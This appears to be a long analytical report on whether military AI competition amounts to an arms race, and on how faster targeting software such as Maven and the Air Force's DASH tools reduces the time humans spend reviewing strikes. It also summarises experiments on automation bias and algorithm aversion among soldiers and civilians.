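China's armed forces say their modernisation aims at "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps commanders decide and unmanned systems do more of the fighting. In Chinese doctrine, this follows mechanisation, which gave armies engines and armour, and "informatisation", which connected them through sensors and networks. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

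Rivalry with the United States is part of China's stated reason for pursuing intelligentisation. In the white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warned of a growing technological gap. But Chinese doctrine also describes intelligentisation as a stage that every modern army will reach, so China would probably pursue it to some extent even if its relations with Washington were good.

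Purchasing records are more informative than doctrine. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military records from 2020, and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2025, researchers at the same centre counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two counts relied on different methods, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Both leave out secret purchases, and a contract for image-recognition software doesn't show whether any unit uses it.

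China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025. That is below the 10% that Wallace required for an arms race, though most outside estimates of China's military spending are well above the official figures. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed unmanned aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade was evidence that the vehicles exist, but not that they can choose targets or that many units have them.

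China officially opposes an arms race in AI. At the UN talks in 2018, its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2021, they urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. A government that sincerely wanted restraint might still develop the weapons in case others refused, and one that was stalling would do the same, which creates the problem Jervis described of telling a cautious state from an aggressive one.

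### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much clearer evidence of action and reaction. In 2024, Russian units began flying drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, and Ukrainian manufacturers soon produced their own. Ukraine set up a military branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. Russia's mass attacks with long-range Shahed-type drones led Ukraine to develop cheap interceptor drones, and Russia has since used faster, jet-powered attack drones. Jamming has also given both sides a reason to put target-tracking software on their drones.

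Drone production has grown enormously. Ukrainian officials said the country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones piloted by video in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia's supply for 2024 was more than 1.5 million. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and the totals are a poor measure of autonomy. According to Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 used AI.

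Both armies are fielding these weapons to meet an immediate battlefield need. Their exchange of countermeasures is better evidence of a race than the totals are. Each new type of drone or defence is a response to something the enemy has recently done, often within months. The totals alone would not prove a race, because the fighting uses up drones and each side would have to keep replacing them even if the technology did not change.

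### India, Pakistan and Turkey

India and Pakistan used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time during four days of fighting in May 2025. Later that month, an Indian drone industry group told Reuters that India might spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the level before the conflict. Pakistan was seeking help from China and Turkey to develop its own drones. The timing fits an arms race better than anything in the American budget does. However, an industry group benefits from a high forecast, and this one covered all drones, not just those with much autonomy.

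Turkey's drone programme owes more to industrial policy. Turkish governments supported domestic manufacturers partly because the United States would not sell Turkey armed drones. Baykar, the best known of these companies, earned about 90% of its revenue from exports in 2024. A country that makes drones for export can expand production even if no rival does. But its customers may well be arming against rivals, as Azerbaijan was before it used Turkish and Israeli drones against Armenian forces in 2020.

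### How methods reach the great powers

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a weaker state. They judge such wars likely to speed up military AI competition, because the fighting demonstrates new methods and spreads them. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75% on the British intelligence scale they use. They make no claim about the size of the effect.

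Some methods spread when one military copies another's weapon. Iran supplied Shahed attack drones to Russia in 2022, and Russia then built a factory to make them. The US military developed a cheap drone called LUCAS from the Shahed design and announced in December 2025 that it had sent a squadron of them to the Middle East. A middle power's design entered service with two much stronger powers in about three years.

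Data from a war can be as useful as the weapons, because targeting software learns from examples and footage of real attacks shows things that are hard to stage, such as camouflaged vehicles in smoke. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had about two million hours of footage by the end of 2024. In the January strategy, Hegseth lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of American operations among the country's main advantages over its rivals.

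Soldiers also take home skills that are hard to write down, such as how to avoid countermeasures or fit drones into an existing plan of attack. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge through a working network. North Korean troops who fought in Russia's Kursk region encountered Ukrainian drones there.

Drug cartels in Mexico are a more doubtful example. They carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Journalists later reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but most of the growth in attacks came before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues add that the transfer so far has been of human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

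Methods that suit one war may fail in another. A small drone that can attack trenches a few kilometres away can't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. This may be one reason Hegseth drew a lesson about adapting quickly instead of recommending a particular drone.

The war in Ukraine also makes an arms race between other countries harder to detect. American and Chinese officers can both study the war and conclude that they need more drones. Their programmes would then grow at the same time even if neither government was reacting to the other.

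### How far the term fits

The case that the United States and China are in an arms race rests mainly on each government's stated reasons. The Pentagon announced Replicator as a counter to China, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the drones were intended particularly for the Pacific. In its white paper, China makes the corresponding complaint about the United States. Lessons from the war in Ukraine can explain the Pentagon's interest in cheap drones, but rivalry with China helps explain why it wants so many. The fourfold increase in the request for autonomous systems is also too large to be routine modernisation.

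Much of the case against there being an arms race rests on overall spending. Senate appropriators calculate that their bill would be the largest annual American defence budget ever, adjusted for inflation, but only 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. Autonomous systems would make up about 3.6% of the full $1.5 trillion request. These figures are evidence against a general arms build-up on the scale of the Cold War, but weaker evidence against a race to build better software.

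A stronger objection is that nobody has publicly traced a particular American purchase to a Chinese one, or the reverse. The United States explained its request by pointing to Ukraine, and the request's progress has depended on Congress. China's contract records show sustained buying, but not a jump in response to an American programme. A rise in Chinese orders for counter-drone weapons soon after the launch of the Autonomous Warfare Command would be more convincing evidence of an arms race, especially if American forces then changed their drones to defeat those weapons.

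The evidence therefore supports calling the contest between Russia and Ukraine an arms race, and makes the term plausible for India and Pakistan. It also supports saying that the United States and China are serious rivals in how quickly they can adopt military AI, but it remains uncertain whether they are reacting to each other's actual weapons.

Some evidence already supports Scharre's worry that talk of a race would weaken testing. In the January strategy, Hegseth lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Trump's June order partly counters this by calling for standard testing methods and a test range for national security AI. The effect on any particular weapon will depend on which tests the board waives for it.

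## How faster operations reduce human review

Faster operations can leave less room for human judgement in three ways. A person may still approve every target (a human "in the loop") but have less time for each one. The weapon may attack unless somebody stops it within seconds, as some missile defences do (a human "on the loop"). Or jamming may cut a drone's radio link, so that the drone finishes its attack with nobody able to intervene (a human "out of the loop").

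Shorter approvals are the hardest of these changes for outsiders to notice, because the rules and the chain of command can stay the same.

### From sensor feed to strike order

The Maven Smart System is probably the best documented example of software that speeds up approvals. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The data-analysis company Palantir is the main contractor. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses the system. These headquarters run American operations in a region or a field such as space.

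Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for the Middle East, had connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources by 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Such a system can combine sources such as drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models search the video and satellite images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.

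A user then selects a target on the map. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software passes the request up the chain of command. After approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watches the sensor feeds to see what the strike did. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

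Much of the time saved comes from joining these steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to work across eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Language models now let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official, speaking to Manson, estimated that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a fivefold increase.

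*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American history. But the exercises used simulations and practice targets, which don't have civilians moving around them, so the comparison is better evidence about handling data than about the judgements that humanitarian law requires.

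The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed the system at full scale. Defense One reported from military fact sheets that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace then fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, an average of about 460 a day. By 6 April CENTCOM had counted more than 13,000, which implies about 280 a day after that initial period.

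Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much of that pace was due to Maven. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI at war* that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The number of available bombers and missiles also limits how many targets a force can strike, regardless of its software.

### How much time each target gets

The number of people who reviewed the targets in Iran is not public. The 20-person cell worked in an exercise, and Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, so combining the two published figures can only illustrate the scale of the problem.

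If 20 people work without pause for 24 hours to review 1,000 targets, they have 28.8 person-minutes for each target. Two thousand people would have 48 person-hours for each. If the 20 people work 12-hour shifts, they have only 14.4 person-minutes per target, or about seven minutes each if two of them must study every target. In that time they have to check what the object is and who is near it, choose a weapon, and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

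Averages hide what happens when targets arrive faster than people can review them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, uses a simple measure:

load = arrivals × review time ÷ reviewers

The load on reviewers is the number of targets arriving per hour, multiplied by the hours each review takes and divided by the number of reviewers on duty. At a load of 1, the reviewers are busy every minute, and above 1 the backlog keeps growing. A thousand targets a day is 41.7 an hour. If each review takes one person half an hour and 20 people are on duty, the load is 41.7 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 1.04. The reviewers finish 40 targets an hour, so the backlog grows by 1.7 targets every hour.

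| Targets | Reviewers on duty | Time per review | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 20 | 30 minutes | 1.04 | 40 waiting after a day |
| 1,000 a day | 10 | 30 minutes | 2.08 | 520 waiting after a day |
| 1,000 a day | 26 | 30 minutes | 0.80 | Reviewers keep up |
| 400 a day | 20 | 30 minutes | 0.42 | Reviewers keep up easily |
| 1,000 an hour | 20 | 30 minutes | 25 | 960 waiting after an hour |
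| 1,000 an hour | 20 | 1 minute | 0.83 | Reviewers keep up |

Waits can also be long when the load is just below 1, because targets tend to arrive in bursts. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely, the standard formula gives an average wait of nearly three hours with 21 reviewers, 19 minutes with 22 and about one minute with 26. A commander with a growing queue can find more reviewers, strike fewer targets or shorten each review. Shortening reviews is easiest because it needs no extra staff and any mistakes come to light only later, if at all.

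The rows with 1,000 targets an hour are closer to real plans than they look. Probasco reports that army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people made all of those decisions, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each. Half-hour reviews would need at least 500 people.

For Iran, the first-day figure probably exaggerates the time pressure. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. If 20 people had spent 90 eight-hour days on the 1,000 targets, each target would have received 14.4 person-hours of work. But files can go out of date, as they had for a school in Minab that an American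 missile hit that day. The first-day figure is a better guide to the time pressure for targets that appear during the fighting, such as moving missile launchers.

### Human and machine planners compared

After staff choose a target, they have to plan how to strike it. Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested how much faster software can do this. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management. Military staff then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. A later experiment, MASH, combined several tools.

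| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Disputed |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Planning operations across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of human plans viable, 97% for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying, matching and planning together | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No error rates in the first reports |

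The speed figures vary a good deal with the method of counting. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared plans per second in DASH 2 and found the software 400 times as fast. Comparing only the times, 16 minutes for people and eight seconds for the software, gives 120. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the increase at sixteenfold, with thirty times as many solutions. One participant said the process took about ten minutes without the tools, not 16. For the first DASH, the Air Force had reported a sevenfold increase in speed and said the software made no more mistakes than people did.

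Officials also disagreed about the quality of the DASH 2 plans. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme's team, said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. But the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

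Both accounts could be true. If software makes mistakes at the same rate as people but produces far more plans, it produces far more bad plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be flawed, and a person reading all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions, so a person wouldn't have to read them all, but would then depend on the ranking. Subtle errors, such as the one involving the infrared sensor, also take expertise to spot.

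In DASH 3, the software seemed to do better on quality as well as speed. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the official results, which are the 97% and 48% in the table. But 97% was the best tool's score, so it overstates how well the software did in general. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions". The organisers also simulated the weather by hand, with events such as airfield closures, so DASH 3 was a limited test of whether the software would avoid mistakes like the one with the infrared sensor.

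The human planners were also at a disadvantage. Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but one problem was protecting a drifting warship. They also had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, and the company with the best tool had reworked all of those documents so its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

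DASH 3 is still good evidence that software can help people with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence about human review, because the published times cover producing a plan, not checking it. Officers who spend 19 minutes building a plan learn its weak points as they work, whereas an officer who receives a finished plan has to look for them. If a proper check takes five minutes, the full process takes about six, which is still about three times faster than 19. But a commander who has heard that planning takes under a minute may not allow time for the check.

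### From approval to veto

Some attacks leave no time for approval. Suppose a warship's radar detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, roughly where it comes over the horizon. The ship's computers need ten seconds to work out its path. The defending missile must hit it at least six kilometres from the ship, and takes ten seconds to fly that far. If the incoming missile travels at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the crew have 50 seconds to decide. At 900 metres a second, they have about three. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to a fifteenth because the computers and the defending missile still need 20 seconds between them.

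These are round numbers for a made-up ship, but time limits like these are why designers give the crew a veto instead. Three seconds might be enough to press a button, but it is hardly enough to find out whether the radar is wrong. The captain has to do most of the judging earlier, when switching the weapon on.

When reviewers fall behind, the attacks they haven't reviewed wait if each one needs approval, but go ahead if reviewers have only a veto. At the load of 2.08 in the table above, a rule requiring approval would leave 520 targets waiting after a day. Under a veto with a short deadline, those 520 attacks, 52% of the total, would go ahead without review.

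Letting a weapon fire unless an operator vetoes it may be acceptable for a gun covering open sea, but much less so for strikes on vehicles in a town. A government could nevertheless switch from requiring approval to relying on a veto by changing software settings and procedures, and might be tempted to do so when targets queue up.

### When the radio link fails

Jamming also removes the person, even when there are enough staff with enough time, because their instructions can't reach the drone. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists the ability to keep working without a signal, at least in theory, among the military attractions of autonomous weapons.

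The usual solution in Ukraine is partial autonomy. The pilot chooses the target, and software completes the attack if the link fails, as in the earlier example of the drone and the tank.

The military benefit seems large. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from five to ten to fewer than two. These are field estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and hit rates depend on the pilot, the weather and the strength of the jamming. The rates also count any hit on what the pilot marked, even if the pilot marked the wrong thing.

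The earlier a drone loses its link to the operator, the longer it flies without anyone able to call off the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 400 metres from the target arrives 20 seconds later. If it loses the link two kilometres away, it flies for another 100 seconds, which gives civilians much more time to come near the target. An enemy with stronger jammers can cut the link earlier, so the drone's designers have a reason to hand more of the flight to software. They may then also want the drone to look for another target if the first one disappears, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

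Extra reviewers don't help when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. A fibre-optic cable avoids the jamming, but the drone can fly only as far as its cable. Designers could also make the drone abandon its attack whenever the link fails. That would preserve human control, but it would let the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer, so an army at war is unlikely to choose it. A compromise would be to let the drone continue only if it is within a few seconds of the target when the link fails.

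### Why each side fears being slower

Commanders have a sound tactical reason to want speed. Suppose a rocket launcher stays in place for ten minutes after firing, and the other side needs eight minutes to find and hit it. If a check adds four minutes, the shells land two minutes after the launcher has left. The same delay would not make an attack on a bridge miss, because a bridge does not move.

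The tactical reason for reducing review leads to competition because an army often needs to be faster than its enemy. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety measures lower a team's score, and minutes spent on review can similarly put an army at a disadvantage in combat. If both armies drop the four-minute check, both fire sooner and learn to move their launchers sooner, so neither may gain much. But an army that restored the check alone would be worse off.

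American officials describe the contest as one of speed. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". Klare reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said during the war with Iran that AI tools help leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Palantir sells a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that such a system makes an adversary obsolete.

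Governments can't easily observe how carefully their rivals review targets, so they may assume that rivals review them carelessly. An officer who believes President Trump's claim that competitors have little regard for human oversight will find it hard to defend a slower procedure.

The war with Iran suggests that a strong military may shorten its reviews to strike more targets, and not only out of fear of a faster enemy. Iran was much the weaker side, and Klare writes that American officials valued Maven's speed because it let them keep striking Iranian forces before those forces could recover.

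### When automation gives people more time

Defenders of these systems say automation can improve human judgement by taking over clerical work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

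Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but they show how the argument could work. Suppose a team has 100 working hours a day and spends ten hours on each of ten targets, including 18 minutes of analysis per target. Software then reduces data collection to one hour per target. If the team still handles ten targets, it can spend nine hours analysing each. If the commander raises the number to 77, analysis falls back to 18 minutes per target. At 100 targets, data collection takes up the entire day, so a tenfold saving in clerical work can't support a tenfold increase in targets without more staff.

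The little evidence available suggests that commanders will use much of the time saved to do more. In MASH, an air battle manager said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force presented this as a success. After a further DASH experiment, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said a well-designed team of people and software can free up operators' "cognitive resources". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes her but gives no times or error rates to support the claim.

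The argument is strongest for targets that stay put, because reviewers lose nothing by using the saved hours to look again. It also depends on commanders limiting the number of targets per reviewer or setting a minimum time for each review. Otherwise, the time saved will probably go into more strikes. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as the time to intervene shrinks, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Extra time helps only if people use it to question what is on the screen, and automation bias can stop them from doing so.

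Better sensors can give people more time even in missile defence. If an aircraft with a powerful radar detected the 900-metre-a-second missile 100 kilometres from the ship and passed on the data at once, the crew would have 84 seconds to decide instead of three. Against a missile twice as fast, they would have about 32 seconds.

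## How people respond to a machine's targeting advice

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations adds a real check only by rejecting wrong ones at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects a tenth of the list at random leaves 900 targets, of which about 45 are wrong. The share of wrong targets is still about 5%, although the officer has rejected 100 targets.

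People who review a machine's targeting advice can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as an ambulance parked beside a real launcher, because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

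Aversion to a machine's advice can also be deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

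### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies whatever its radar detects. It can fire by itself or leave that decision to the crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The supposed missile appeared to be heading towards the battery's crew. They sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

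In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry reported several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path happened to fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had trained on generic threats rather than on those they would meet in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked communication links to its headquarters that could have given the crew a wider picture. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

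On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned in training to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

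The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission, but trust in the computer only partly explains it. They checked the only other evidence they had by looking for a reply to an identification signal. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification of the target as a missile, but an aircraft with broken equipment wouldn't have replied either. A more sceptical crew with the same screen might well have fired too.

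### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

Participants started with five practice rounds, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft, and part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. In the others they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training"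 or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. With two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answers in roughly 46% of disagreements.

How often participants changed an answer on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The curve was steepest for familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about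 AI, with probabilities of 19%, 29% and 22% from least to most familiar.

Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so many had little to lose by taking advice. The share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one is a better measure of whether people really checked the advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

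### Soldiers and cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original sample. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

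The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the cadets' percentages seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, about the number of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

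Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars often assume, without testing it, that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, but he cautions that the finding comes from a single study.

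The participants and the interface make this study more relevant to real targeting than the aircraft task. But a difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, not whether they catch wrong targets. A soldier could approve 90% of the human officers' targets and 80% of the software's without looking closely at either. The finding is also hard to reconcile with accounts of cursory approval in Gaza, though volunteers in a study may take more care than staff with a long queue of targets.

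### When people can check for themselves

Two other experiments had conflicting results. In the first, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed the cadets' decisions, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

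In one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that the cadets decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger carried a rifle but only about three times in ten when the object was a camera, so they often shot an unarmed person. Ignoring the software protected the cadets from its mistakes, but it also meant they missed advice that could have corrected their own.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the reverse among civilian participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers in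 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online, and accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

A likely reason for the difference is that the Australian cadets could see the stranger throughout, whereas the civilians had only a weak memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. In the laboratory, participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at 49% on average, compared with 66% for those who did not.

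| Experiment | Participants | Evidence they could check | Time to decide | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Continuous view of the person | About 20 seconds | No significant effect |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Partly hidden aircraft and a guide | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | Followed wrong advice in about 8% of cases (cadets) and 18% (civilians) |
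| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | Memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds | No limit | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |

The experiments differ in many other ways, so the table is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, reviewers will probably resist a wrong label when they are looking at clear video of a tank, and will probably defer more when they are told that software has identified a fighter from phone records and movements, because they have much less to check.

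### Time pressure and missed objects

In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time and changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so it isn't clear how much of the increase was due to time.

Civilian studies have better isolated the effect of time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises several. In one, people who made a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation were more likely to adopt it if they had more time. In another, people saw the recommendation first, and those in a hurry were less likely to depart from it. Time pressure may therefore make people stick to whatever came first, whether that is their own judgement or the machine's. Targeting software such as Maven puts its recommendation first. A third study found that, under time pressure,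 showing the recommendation first also produced faster answers with similar accuracy.

Researchers have studied errors of omission much less. Kahn and colleagues could not test for them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. Someone who gives too much weight to a recommended target can at least see the others on the screen, but nobody can reconsider a target that the software has filtered out, or notice a clinic next to it.

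### Remedies at the screen

The West Point results seem to support training most directly as a remedy, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, took the test three years after the civilians, and scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference between the groups in the test itself remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, neither of which had a significant effect. Something about the cadets seems to have protected them, but it may not have been their knowledge of AI.

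The nine-country curve is a reason to be careful with short courses. If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, a one-day introduction to AI could move an operator from the bottom of the curve to the peak. This is a guess, because the curve compares different people rather than the same people before and after a course. The Tornado inquiry suggests more specific training, in which crews practise on false alarms.

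Simple warnings have had mixed results. Dobos and colleagues told their cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored even the correct ones. The civilians in the robot experiments heard a similar warning but mostly deferred anyway.

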